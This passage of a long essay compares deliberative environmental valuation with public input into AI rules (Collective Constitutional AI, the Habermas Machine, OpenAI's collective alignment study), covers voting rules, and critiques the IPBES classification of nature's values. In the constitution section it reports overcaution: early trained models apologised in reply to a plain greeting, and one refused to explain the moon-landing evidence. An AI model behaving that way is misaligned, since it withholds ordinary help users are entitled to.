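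Participants' influence on one another is harder to measure. Kenter and colleagues note that people's answers can change because of new knowledge and other people's reasons, but also because of peer pressure, power and the wish to look good. One angler in the marine study said, "You've talked me up to £20 but I'm not going up to £40", which could reflect persuasion, bargaining or both. The convergence among Inner Forth residents is similarly ambiguous.

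Defenders reply that people who wanted to look generous would have raised their sums, and the sums fell. That counts against one kind of pressure but doesn't rule out conformity, because once a few people have argued that £10 is too much, it is easiest to agree with them. The researchers also note that participants whose friends and family favoured conservation did not offer more in the workshops and if anything offered less, but those friends and family were not present. A better test would be to have people vote secretly after the group decision and see how many returned to their earlier figure.

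Organisers influence the result as well. In the marine study they gave the opening presentation, supplied the list of values and led the discussion, though they also used their position to draw out quiet participants and restrain dominant ones. Jury members are better protected from this influence because they can question witnesses from opposing sides and, as in Ely, add options that the organisers had not considered. Survey designers also influence results through their wording, but other researchers can repeat a questionnaire word for word with a new sample, which they cannot do with a four-day conversation.

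### Protests and the price at the end

One hope was that discussion would reduce protest responses, since people who object to a question could raise the objection and hear an answer. In the marine study, protest responses increased. In the survey, 15% of participants said that the money should come from another source, such as taxes, compared with 26% after the first part of the workshop and 22% after the stories and values.

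Kenter and colleagues offer three explanations. The presentation gave details of government policy that put some anglers off. People had four hours to think, compared with about 20 minutes for the survey. A few vocal objectors also announced their position before anyone wrote down a sum, which may have encouraged others to follow. The first two explanations would mean that the protests were better informed, and the third that dominant speakers influenced the result. Zoltán Szabó had reported fewer protests after discussion in a 2011 biodiversity study that also used a fair price, so the effect of discussion probably depends on what people hear and how they would have to pay.

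The researchers then excluded everyone who had protested at any stage. This removed 45% of the 95 people who had completed both the survey and a workshop, leaving the 52 whose answers appear in the table. Participants had spent an afternoon discussing justice and responsibility, but the averages omit many of those who concluded that a donation was the wrong way to pay.

This supports a more general argument by the economists Clive Spash and Alex Lo that attaching a price undoes the deliberation. They distinguish three kinds of discussion. The first only helps people work out what they would pay, the second brings in duties and rights, and in the third the group also decides on what terms to value the thing. If the discussion always ends in a sum of money, people may argue from duty, kinship or fairness, but the result looks the same as if they had all been thinking as consumers.

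The charge is strongest against individual payments after discussion, where the sum is supposed to measure what the place is worth to each person. Defenders can answer that the stories and reasons remain on record beside the figure, but an official who needs a number for a cost-benefit analysis can ignore them. The charge is weaker when the group has to decide how to spend money. In Hastings, participants had to divide an imaginary European grant of £45 million between policies for the town, and they reached agreement. They looked for projects that served several goals, such as improving the harbour arm, which would protect the town from the sea and shelter the fishing fleet. Even so, they resisted the format and wanted to rank the policies without money as well, pointing out that the amount they gave a policy reflected its cost as much as its value. For example, a harbour arm costs more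 than a school project even if the school project matters more to the town.

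## Public deliberation about how AI should behave

Members of the public can help write the rules that developers train a model to follow, and three projects have tested ways to do this since 2023. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans to write a constitution for a language model. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a divided group can accept. OpenAI compared its rulebook with the preferences of people in 19 countries. None of these projects was a valuation exercise, so the comparison with environmental valuation is an inference, but researchers' questions about deliberative valuation apply to them too.

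| | Public constitution | Habermas Machine | OpenAI's 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people discuss? | No, they voted on one another's proposals | Only through an AI mediator | No, they worked alone |
| What happened to dissent? | Left out of the constitution, kept in the published votes | Partly written into the group's statement | Kept in the published data, mostly left out of the proposals |
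| Who framed the questions? | Researchers, though participants could add statements | Researchers, with help from an AI model | OpenAI |
| What did the result decide? | The rules of an experimental model | Nothing outside the experiment | Which changes OpenAI's staff considered |

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic's employees had written the constitution Claude used in 2023. To find out what the public would write instead, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults for *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), matching the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants also had to say that they had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had produced many confused statements. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the sample represents Americans interested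 in AI better than it represents all Americans.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants could add their own after casting 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person. Participants could oppose a statement by voting against it or submitting a competing one, but they couldn't ask its author for reasons.

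The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicate, hateful, nonsensical or irrelevant, which left 275. Polis then sorted the voters into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying its support in the two groups:

$$\text{consensus} = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group A}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group B})$$

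Suppose group A contains 80% of the voters. A statement supported by 98% of group A and 70% of group B has 92% support overall but scores only 0.69. A statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second, less popular statement would enter the constitution.

This rule gives each group something close to a veto, which protects a small group from rules it dislikes but doesn't help it add a rule that only its own members want. It also kept both sides of a real dispute out of the constitution: one statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. The model still has to handle questions on which the two conflict, without guidance from the public's rules.

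The researchers based the cut-off on Anthropic's constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, because they didn't know whether training would work with a much longer list. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". Merging also changes how often an idea is used in training. Constitutional AI draws principles at random, so three separate principles against racism would come up about three times as often as one combined principle. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's blog post about the experiment, says that keeping the duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better, and that the researchers aren't sure they chose correctly.

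About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour instead of prohibiting bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. It also explained the evidence for the moon landing when asked whether the landing was faked, while the other model refused to answer. Both models' answers to opinion polls were closer to liberals' answers than to conservatives'.

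The blog post reports no significant difference in how harmless people found the models. The later paper reports a 22-point lead for the model with Anthropic's constitution on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players, and describes the lead as only just significant. On the usual version of that scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53 comparisons in 100, so raters found the model with the public's rules equally harmless or only slightly less so.

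The public voted on principles, but the researchers made some of the most important decisions themselves, including how to balance helpfulness and harmlessness. Early versions of both models were so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for harmful earlier responses. The researchers fixed this by giving the training data on harmlessness less weight, and found that this weight mattered far more than they had expected. They also trained both models on the same collection of requests, which they now think was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those requests. They had no direct way to measure whether a model followed its constitution.

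The public constitution as a whole was used only in research. In its documentation for the Claude 3 models, released in March 2024, Anthropic said it had adopted one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles for Claude with a much longer document written by its staff, so that principle probably no longer applies in its original form.

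### A machine that drafts common ground

The Habermas Machine is designed to help participants produce a text together, which the Polis vote never required. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that reasonable people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. They deliberated about public policy questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, rather than AI behaviour, but developers could use the same procedure to draft rules for a model.

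A group of about five people works through one question in roughly 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion with reasons.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model, a reward model that takes each person's written opinion into account, predicts how that person would rank the drafts. The system combines these predicted rankings as if they were ballots.
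4. Participants see a few of the winning drafts, rank them for real, and write criticisms of the top one.
5. The system drafts new statements that take the criticisms into account, and participants vote again.

The system therefore holds a simulated election before each real one. It counts the ballots with a rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Otherwise, ten versions of a popular statement might lose to a single unpopular one. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay from the same research team, the simulated election contributed more to participants' approval than any other part of the system.

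To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no more likely to summarise the opinions fairly or include the minority's view. The human mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus, but they were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced facilitator. The human mediators' drafts also didn't go through a round of criticism. That round clearly helps, since in three further samples between 64% and 68% of participants preferred the machine's revised statement to its first one. The preference held in a separate experiment that compared revisions made with and without access to the criticisms.

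People's own views also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points, and if one person in the minority switches sides, it scores 60. Agreement rose after the machine mediated but not when participants only read one another's opinions. The team found the same convergence in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of UK residents.

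More agreement is not always an improvement. Support for the majority's position grew on average, and it is impossible to tell from the scores whether minorities had heard a better argument or had given in. The British marine workshops had the same problem. The machine has some protection against this, because its first drafts reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and its revisions gave the minority more than its proportional share. A bigger worry is that the reward model may predict some people's rankings worse than others'. The essay points out that language models may be less accurate for people who don't write standard English, and those people would then have less influence in the simulated election without anybody noticing.

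*Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post on the experiment, accepts that the findings are statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Users of the Habermas Machine write to a mediator and never speak to one another. If the marine workshops had used it, the other participants would have read a statement of about 126 words instead of hearing the tearful diver's story, which would probably have been reduced to a general remark about the beauty of the sea. This loss matters more for a question about a place people love than for one like the voting age.

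### OpenAI's rulebook and the crowd

OpenAI began its work on public input in 2023 with grants for ten experiments. One produced the "moral graph", a map of the values people consider wisest in particular situations. In January 2024 the company announced a Collective Alignment team to build on the experiments, as Silicon Republic reported. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people followed. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* notes that these studies were not yet representative but influenced some changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave.

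The largest published exercise is OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible replies to each request, explained their ranking and rated criteria for a good reply. The participants could all read English and were not required to read the Model Spec.

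OpenAI then had a language model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time, most often on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed most about political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preference data probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what the model had already learned about people's preferences, and not from the Model Spec.

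OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, an AI system suggested new wording and kept the suggestions that brought its rankings closer to the crowd's. In the other, a researcher read the participants' reasons and wrote proposals that included subtler points, such as how people wanted a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. Nobody showed the participants the final proposals to check that the wording expressed what they had meant. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which proposals to adopt.

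OpenAI accepted a clarification that models may write political content for a general audience, whatever the topic. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI turned down two changes that participants had supported. One would have allowed more political content tailored to particular people, and the other, which OpenAI put off pending more research, would have allowed erotica for consenting adults. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes the clarification and still forbids messages designed to manipulate the politics of a specific person or group.

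OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content is defensible. A participant who sees one persuasive letter has no reason to think about a campaign sending ten million, and OpenAI says its study was not designed to capture such wider effects. But a jury could have heard from an expert on political manipulation before deciding. OpenAI instead asked for individual reactions and set some aside partly because they were individual, so nobody learned what the same people would have thought after hearing about the danger.

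A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published the criteria that participants had written and rated. The full version has about 15 criteria per request, and they often conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should leave out religious commentary, and another is that it should include the relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria per request, and the researchers say it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

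Scores based on either version matched the crowd's average ranking of new replies about three quarters of the time. Because this test compares the scores with an average, it can't show how much worse the shorter version, without the conflicting criteria, represents people whose views are far from the average. The study also made it hard for unusual ideas to gain support, because participants never saw the criteria that others had written in, whereas on Polis a stranger's proposal could persuade a thousand people.

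### Same votes, different winners

All three projects combined many people's answers, each in a different way. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue that developers should choose the method deliberately, with help from *social choice theory*, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Their example has 23 voters, who could be people ranking three replies to a controversial question.

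| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under *instant runoff*, the reply with the fewest first places drops out and its supporters' votes go to their next choice. C has only 6 first places, against 8 for A and 9 for B. Four of C's supporters then move to A and two to B, and A wins by 12 to 11. Under the *Borda count*, a reply gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Under a third rule, *ranked pairs*, B wins, even though the ballots are the same in all three cases.

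A developer who trains a reward model on many people's choices is using a voting rule, even if they have never thought about voting rules. Suppose each of the 23 people compares every pair of replies, and the developer fits a single set of Bradley–Terry scores to all the choices. The scores rank the replies by how many comparisons they win, which is the same order as the Borda count, so the reward model would give C the highest score. A majority prefers B to C, by 13 to 10, but the developer could not tell this from the scores.

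Organisers cannot avoid choosing between rules for combining people's votes, even by inventing a new one. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. He required that if everybody prefers A to B, the group does too, and that the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two. With three or more options, the only rules that meet all these conditions make one person a dictator. Most practical rules let the group's ranking of A and B depend on how people rank other options, but they do so in different ways. The choice of rule can therefore change the winner, and an organiser who makes it after seeing the votes could use that choice to influence the result. Publishing the rule and the reasons for it before the vote prevents this. Publishing the votes, as Huang and colleagues did, lets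 others check what would have won under a different rule.

Developers may not need a single winner, either. Conitzer and colleagues mention rules that select several options which together represent the voters, and a model could list those options in one reply. That would suit a question about the voting age, but not a request that the model must either carry out or refuse.

### Broad and shallow, or small and deep

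Making 34 clicks on Polis is not deliberation by the standards of a citizens' jury. Huang and colleagues present the process as a compromise between voting and discussion, and there is a good case for such compromises. The political scientist James Fishkin argues that a public process can't easily combine equal influence, mass participation and careful thought. A national vote gives up careful thought, a citizens' assembly gives up mass participation, and an open online forum gives up equality because organised groups can dominate it.

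A large vote with less deliberation represents the public much better than a small jury. A jury of 16 can easily miss a group that makes up a tenth of the population, but a random sample of 1,002 would almost always include 80 to 120 of its members, enough to show whether they vote differently from everyone else. Many people who can't spare four days can spare half an hour, and a confident speaker can't steer people who vote alone at home. For a rule that will affect millions of users, a rough picture of the whole population's views may be more useful than the considered opinion of a few people.

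This defence is strongest when people already understand the choice, as when they decide whether a chatbot should present both sides of a political argument. It is much weaker when people can't see the important consequences in any single reply, as with tailored political persuasion. The two designs can also be combined. A small, well-informed group could work out the options and arguments, and a large sample could then vote on them. That way, the question would not be framed by employees of the company that will use the answer.

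Tessler and colleagues' Habermas Machine may eventually make in-depth deliberation less laborious. It takes seconds to write a statement that would take a person several minutes, and in principle it could handle opinions from a very large group. Its published tests used small groups, however, and a statement that five people can all accept may become very vague when it has to satisfy 50,000.

### Advice and decisions

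Ovadya and colleagues distinguish *advisory* public input, which an organisation may ignore, from *binding* processes, whose results it must follow. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) summarises their work as also covering processes that the public can start and processes that decide how decisions are made. OpenAI's study was advisory in this sense. The votes on Polis came close to binding the researchers, but only for an experimental model, and Anthropic could choose what to use from them for Claude.

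Advisory input can still change products. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it trains and tests its models against the Spec, so the clarification on political content is probably the clearest case of a public exercise affecting widely used models. But the same post says that a group of OpenAI staff approves the final text, and the 2025 study adds that the company is less likely to accept public proposals about the rules with the highest authority.

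Companies have reasons to keep the final say. They are responsible for the harm their models do, and a thousand people reviewing examples could approve something dangerous without realising it. But companies also have a commercial interest in the outcome, and OpenAI's reviewers weighed the public's preferences alongside product changes already under way. A company that can overrule the public for safety reasons can also do so for other reasons, and outsiders will struggle to tell which applied unless it publishes what people asked for and why it refused. OpenAI did give reasons for its two refusals.

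Slowness is another obstacle. Patients, doctors and advocates helped redesign the formula that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. The result won wide praise, but the process took 20 years. OpenAI tries to write its Model Spec no more than about three months ahead of what its models already do. Binding public decisions would have to be much faster than the kidney consultation, or confined to rules that don't need to change with every new model. The Model Spec already separates hard rules from defaults that users can override. A company could begin by letting the public decide some defaults, where a bad decision would do limited harm and a later vote could reverse it.

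## The intergovernmental classification of nature's values and its critics

Before anyone can price a canyon or put a rule to a vote, someone has to decide which kinds of value to recognise. For nature, governments have an official answer from the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which reviews research on nature much as the IPCC does for climate. Scimex's *Failure to value nature properly has led to the global biodiversity crisis* reports that 82 experts spent four years on the IPBES Values Assessment and representatives of 139 member states approved it in July 2022. Pascual and colleagues wrote its summary for policymakers.

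### From world-views to tonnes of fish

Someone who says that a river matters may be expressing a whole picture of the world, a moral principle, a reason for caring about this river, or a measurement. The assessment separates these layers:

- **World-views** are the ways people understand the world and their place in it. Anthropocentric world-views put people first, and biocentric or ecocentric ones emphasise living things or natural processes. Pluricentric ones have no single centre and focus on relationships among people, other beings and nature.
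- **Knowledge systems** are bodies of knowledge, practices and beliefs, such as academic science or Indigenous and local knowledge.
- **Broad values** are life goals and moral principles, such as prosperity, justice or responsibility.
- **Specific values** are judgements about why nature matters in a particular situation. They can be instrumental, intrinsic or relational.
- **Value indicators** are the measures and descriptions people use, such as tonnes of fish, willingness to pay for a day's angling, or stories about a sacred place.

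People can agree on an indicator but disagree about the values behind it. One person may want more fish species in a river because anglers will pay to catch them, and another because they believe the fish have a right to exist. Pascual and colleagues also report that broad values mostly form early in life and change slowly, whereas specific values shift with the context. If so, a person whose stated price depends on the wording of a survey may still have firm principles.

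The assessment also describes four "life frames", or ways of relating to nature, that cut across the layers. People who live *from* a river value the fish they eat. People who live *with* it believe the fish have a right to thrive, whatever humans need. Those who live *in* its landscape value it as the territory that gives them a sense of place and identity, and those who live *as* nature regard the river as family or as part of themselves. The same person can hold several of these views, and the assessment doesn't rank them. Researchers, however, have favoured living from nature, which was the main frame in 41% of the studies reviewed, while living as nature was the main frame in only 5%.

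### Four families of methods

The assessment counts more than 50 valuation methods and groups them by where the information comes from.

| Family | Source of information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nature-based | Nature itself | Mapping which parts of a valley hold back floods |
| Statement-based | What people say | A contingent valuation survey |
| Behaviour-based | What people do | Comparing house prices near a park and far from it |
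| Integrated | Several of these together | A multi-criteria table like the one for Coronation Hill |

Nature-based methods are by far the most common, used in 68% of the studies. Half of all the indicators are biophysical, such as counts of species, so most of this research doesn't put prices on things. But a count of species doesn't show how much anyone cares about them. It becomes a valuation only if somebody assumes that more species are better, and the people who live in the area may not have been asked. Indigenous peoples' own procedures for valuing their territories don't fit neatly into any of the four families of methods.

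### The comparison rule and a copper mine

The summary recommends three ways for officials to use several kinds of value together. If two values are measured in the same unit, officials can compare them directly. If the units differ but the values share some feature, such as a location, analysts can make them compatible by overlaying them on a map. If neither is possible, the values are incommensurable, and officials should consider them in parallel, for example in respectful discussions with the people affected.

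James, in *Against Relational Value*, describes a project that would need all three. Oak Flat is an area of crags and oak woodland about 40 miles east of Phoenix, Arizona. Resolution Copper, a joint venture of the mining companies Rio Tinto and BHP, plans to hollow out the rock beneath it until the ground collapses, which would leave a crater about two miles wide. The San Carlos Apache regard the place as sacred. James doesn't apply the rule, but it might work like this:

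| What is at stake | Treatment | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from copper, the costs of mining and lost income from visitors | Compare directly | Money |
| Woodland destroyed here and restored elsewhere | Compare directly | Hectares |
| Habitat of an endangered cactus, jobs and places people visit | Make compatible | Layers on one map |
| The Apache's tie to Oak Flat | Consider in parallel | Discussion with the Apache |

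The result depends heavily on who assigns each loss to a row. Anyone who compares hectares assumes that woodland elsewhere can replace the woodland at Oak Flat, but for the Apache that land is itself the sacred place. An official who fills in the second row first may conclude that restoration has already made up for most of the damage.

The rule also doesn't cover discussions that end without agreement, even though the company will still either dig the mine or not. *Diverse values of nature for sustainability* (2023), a later article on the assessment, accepts that incommensurability gives no value automatic priority. It suggests that societies agree in advance on principles for such cases, as several countries have done by adopting the precautionary principle for decisions whose consequences are largely unknown. At Niyamgiri, the Supreme Court supplied a procedure of this kind by sending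 the question to the village assemblies.

The rule's wording is also a problem. Pascual and colleagues write that values which are neither comparable nor compatible cannot be ranked, but, as Chang argues, people may still be able to rank values that share no unit. The later article is better on this point because it recommends "reasoned prioritization" of such values.

Researchers rarely follow the third route. In 56% of the studies, they did not try to bring different values together. About half of the remaining studies compared values directly, and most of the others compared bundles of values or used weights. Fewer than 1% of studies kept values separate and considered them in parallel in a deliberative process.

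The article's example of success is Chilika Lagoon in India, which fish farming and construction had badly damaged. In 1993 it was added to an international list of wetlands in trouble. A new authority brought conservationists, fishers and others into the decisions, and the restoration took account of water flow, incomes, religious sites and the fishers' bond with the local dolphins. In 2001 Chilika became the only Asian wetland to come off the list. Because this happened two decades before the assessment, the case shows that the classification can describe a good process, but not that it can produce one. Broader evidence from more than 8,000 evaluations indicates that involving local communities improves the management of protected areas, which supports listening to local people whether or not a classification is used.

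### What "less than 5%" means

The assessment's most quoted finding is that fewer than 5% of published valuation studies report any use in policy. To get this figure, Barton, Chaplin-Kramer and colleagues (2022), in *Value expression in decision-making*, began with about 79,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 and kept the 44,652 whose title or abstract mentioned a relevant method. They then drew a random sample from these papers, balanced across methods and periods. Twenty-six reviewers classified 1,900 studies by whether each study documented use by stakeholders, mentioned it in passing or didn't mention it.

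The reviewers classified 15.7% of the studies as documenting use, but a check found many likely errors, and the corrected share could be as low as 3.6%. Stakeholders initiated only about 27% of the documented cases. Researchers initiated the rest, which Barton and colleagues regard as tests of a method. If only stakeholder-initiated cases are counted, the share falls to between about 1% and 4.3%. "Less than 5%" is therefore accurate for stakeholder-initiated use, but the share of studies documenting use of any kind could be as high as 15.7%.

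These figures all describe what researchers wrote in journal articles. Articles can't report decisions that officials make after publication, and researchers may never hear of decisions made in private. Barton and colleagues found gaps in official reporting too. Governments had promised to build nature's values into their plans and accounts by 2020, yet about a third of the countries that compiled environmental accounts probably didn't report on that target. The count therefore doesn't show that less than 5% of studies were "finding their way into policy", although the head of the UN Development Programme said so when welcoming the assessment.

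A study can also be used without changing anything. Developers may commission a careful valuation for an environmental impact assessment and then use it to justify limiting the damage instead of avoiding it. The trend in the share of studies documenting use is more informative than its level. The share did not rise in three decades, although the number of studies grew by about 10% a year. Economic studies were hardly more likely than others to document use, which counts against the common belief that officials respond mainly to economic evidence. Barton and colleagues list possible reasons why valuations are not used more, including late results, high costs and doubts about the methods. They also suggest that some political strategies depend on ambiguity, which a clear valuation would remove.

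### Consulting people about the findings

The figures on participation come from a separate sample of 1,163 studies published between 2010 and 2020, which reviewers read in depth. About 44% reported involving stakeholders, usually as a source of data. Only 2% consulted them on the findings, and 1% involved them at every step. These percentages make the field look somewhat worse than it is, because the sample includes many studies that measured ecosystems without asking people any questions. But even among studies that involved stakeholders, only about one in 20 consulted them on the findings. OpenAI's 2025 study also didn't go back to its participants with the results.

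The assessment recommends that researchers first set up a legitimate process, then agree on its purpose, scope and methods, and finally communicate the results and their limits. Bob Watson, who had advised on science policy in Britain and the United States, objected to a draft that seemed to imply that any decision was flawed unless the process was fully inclusive and covered every value. In comments that IPBES published, he could not recall one case in either country that had met this standard, and argued that a partial valuation is "certainly better than none". This is usually true, but less so when the valuation omits what people are fighting over. For example, a cost-benefit analysis of Oak Flat that left out the Apache could make a contested decision look settled.

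### How relational value entered the assessment

Relational value is the newest of the three specific values and the most disputed. The philosopher Barbara Muraca proposed the concept in 2011, and IPBES included it in its 2015 framework. Himes and colleagues credit Kai Chan and colleagues with popularising the term in *Why Protect Nature?* (2016). Chan's group defined relational values as "preferences, principles, and virtues associated with relationships", and said they come from people's relationships with things and responsibilities towards them, not from the things alone.

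In *Relational values*, Himes and Muraca (2018) illustrate the idea with the fishing community of Røst in Norway, where people count struggle and hardship as part of the good life. Hardship is not a service that the sea provides, and a grant that removed the need to fish would not give people the same life. Himes and Muraca also answer an early objection that the category is useless because all values are relational. They agree that valuing always connects someone with something, but people can care about a salmon for different reasons, as food or as kin, and the category is meant to record the reason.

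Several supporters of relational value helped produce the IPBES assessment. Muraca was a lead author of the chapter on the classification, *Conceptualizing the diverse values of nature and their contributions to people* (Anderson, Athayde and colleagues, 2022), and Chan was its review editor. This is normal, since assessments need people who know the subject, and outside reviewers commented on the drafts. But because of this overlap, IPBES's adoption of relational value is not independent evidence that the concept works.

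### Part of who we are

James agrees with the concept's supporters that some values are neither intrinsic nor instrumental, but thinks philosophers already had a clearer term for them, *constitutive value*, which is the value something has as part of a valuable whole. Wendsler Nosie Sr., a former chairman of the San Carlos Apache Tribe, has called Oak Flat "part of our identity as a people". James takes "part of" literally, and so concludes that Oak Flat has constitutive value. An essential part of something, unlike a means to it, has no equally good substitute.

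James argues that the word "relational" leaves it unclear whether a place is valuable or people's tie to it is. The word also wrongly suggests that instrumental and intrinsic value don't depend on relations. A fishing net has instrumental value only because of its relation to the fish it catches. Intrinsic value may depend on relations too, as when someone treasures a letter for its own sake because of who wrote it.

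This vagueness can spoil a survey. Sarah Klain and colleagues gave farmers and tourists in Costa Rica and residents of New England 21 statements about nature, each meant to indicate one kind of value. If respondents agreed that their health is related to the natural environment, the researchers counted this as support for relational value, though it could equally mean that nature is a means to health. They counted disagreement with "Humans have the right to use nature any way we want" as support for intrinsic value, though the respondent might just distrust talk of rights. Klain and colleagues acknowledged that their treatment of intrinsic value was inadequate. James concludes that their study doesn't justify its claim that appeals to relational values may do more for conservation than appeals to intrinsic or instrumental ones.

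The charge of redundancy is at least half right. Himes and Muraca describe relational value partly as "a constitutive component for flourishing". But their account also includes responsibility and care, which fit James's term less well. An Apache elder, for example, may believe that people have a duty to care for Oak Flat, and that the duty would remain even if the place were no longer part of anyone's sense of identity. The language of parts and wholes doesn't express that duty. James could reply that this is an ordinary moral duty and needs no new kind of value. The choice of term matters little to an official deciding on the mine, because on either account another site can't replace this one. It matters more to researchers, who need categories that different people will apply in the same way.

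### A divide between people and nature

A more surprising objection is that the concept separates people from nature. The article *IPBES* (2024) argues that the concept "constrains rather than promotes relational thinking" and entrenches the dualism its supporters want to overcome. The objection is plausible because a special category for ties between people and nature assumes two parties, which fits poorly with the Whanganui saying that the people and the river are each other. A separate category also implies that the other two do not depend on relationships.

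Himes and Muraca partly answer the objection about dualism by arguing that people don't first meet an object and then attach a value to it, because they are already involved with it, as they are with their native language. This removes the dualism from the theory, but it may return in practice when an official has to assign the river's value to one of three categories. The "living as nature" frame helps because it lets people say they are not separate from the river.

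The 2024 article also criticises IPBES for neglecting the harm nature does. People who have lost a home to a flood may feel that an assessment of the river's values ignores them, and policies based on it may be lopsided. IPBES does mention such harm. Its summary says the classification can reveal "detrimental contributions from nature", and the chapter by Anderson and colleagues includes a box on catastrophic events. But the summary illustrates its four frames with a river that feeds people, gives them a home and is part of the family, without mentioning floods. The article would add people's bonds with nature and the trauma that natural events can cause, and it treats neither as simply a value.

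### Loving the wrong things

Nobles (2026), in *The Limits of Relational Values in Biodiversity Ethics*, raises a different objection, that relational value is a poor guide to saving biodiversity. People form attachments to what they know, so a policy based on attachment will neglect obscure species, microbes and damage in distant places. People can also care sincerely about the wrong things. Owners may love the cats they let roam, but those cats kill wildlife. If officials side with the wildlife, Nobles argues, they are relying on an ecological standard that doesn't come from anybody's relationships. Governments that adopt the relational approach will therefore mostly confirm the attachments people already have.

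This is a strong argument against making relational value the foundation of conservation policy. It is weaker against the assessment, which lists relational value alongside instrumental and intrinsic value. An official can openly justify protecting a soil microbe by its instrumental value to farming, or an unloved beetle by its intrinsic value. Himes and Muraca also describe values as open to criticism and change, so cat owners who learn what their pets kill may decide that caring well means keeping their cats indoors. Chan's definition includes principles and virtues as well as feelings, so it allows for the criticism that someone's love is misdirected.

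The cat owner who hears all this and still refuses is a harder case. The classification can record both the owner's love of the cat and the worth of the birds, but it can't determine which should take priority. Nobles wants a standard that creates obligations "even toward what we neither know nor love". IPBES could hardly have supplied one, because its members' world-views differ too much for them to agree on it. A government that uses the classification still has to justify its priorities itself.

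### An economics built on relationships

Some researchers who worked on the assessment now want to change economics itself. In 2025, Kenter and colleagues, including Pascual, criticized *total economic value*, the framework economists commonly use to list what nature is worth. It covers direct uses such as timber, indirect uses such as flood control, the value of keeping options open, and non-use values such as preserving a forest for later generations. Analysts usually express all of these in money and add them up, which assumes that enough of one thing can make up for the loss of another. Kenter and colleagues object that this treats nature as a passive asset separate from people, whereas people also experience it as a place, as part of themselves and as something that acts.

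Their more modest suggestion is to keep the existing framework and find out what people mean by their answers. Studies of non-use value have already found rights, duties and care behind the sums people state, as Blamey did with the Kakadu survey. Researchers could investigate when it makes sense to express such motives in money. They could also test whether relational values are irreplaceable, as the classification assumes. Kenter and colleagues cite research suggesting that this varies with people's income and attachment to a place. If that holds up, officials should not assume that compensation will satisfy everyone with ties to a place, or that it will satisfy no one.

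The more ambitious proposal, *relational biodiversity economics*, would replace the picture of separate individuals who maximise their own well-being with one in which people, nature and values shape one another. Communities would take part in the appraisal. Kenter and colleagues claim that this moves beyond the division between people and nature. It answers part of the 2024 article's complaint, because it treats relationships as basic to everything and not as one category among three. However, they present it as a sketch of foundations. Cost-benefit analysis has survived decades of criticism partly because officials can use it to get an answer about a particular dam by a particular date, and advocates of a relational economics would have to show that it can be used in the same way.

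## What AI research counts as a value

Governments have agreed on a classification of nature's values, though it is disputed. AI alignment has nothing comparable, although its stated aim is to make machines act on human values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 alignment papers for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* to find out what researchers in the field take a value to be.

### Ninety-four papers

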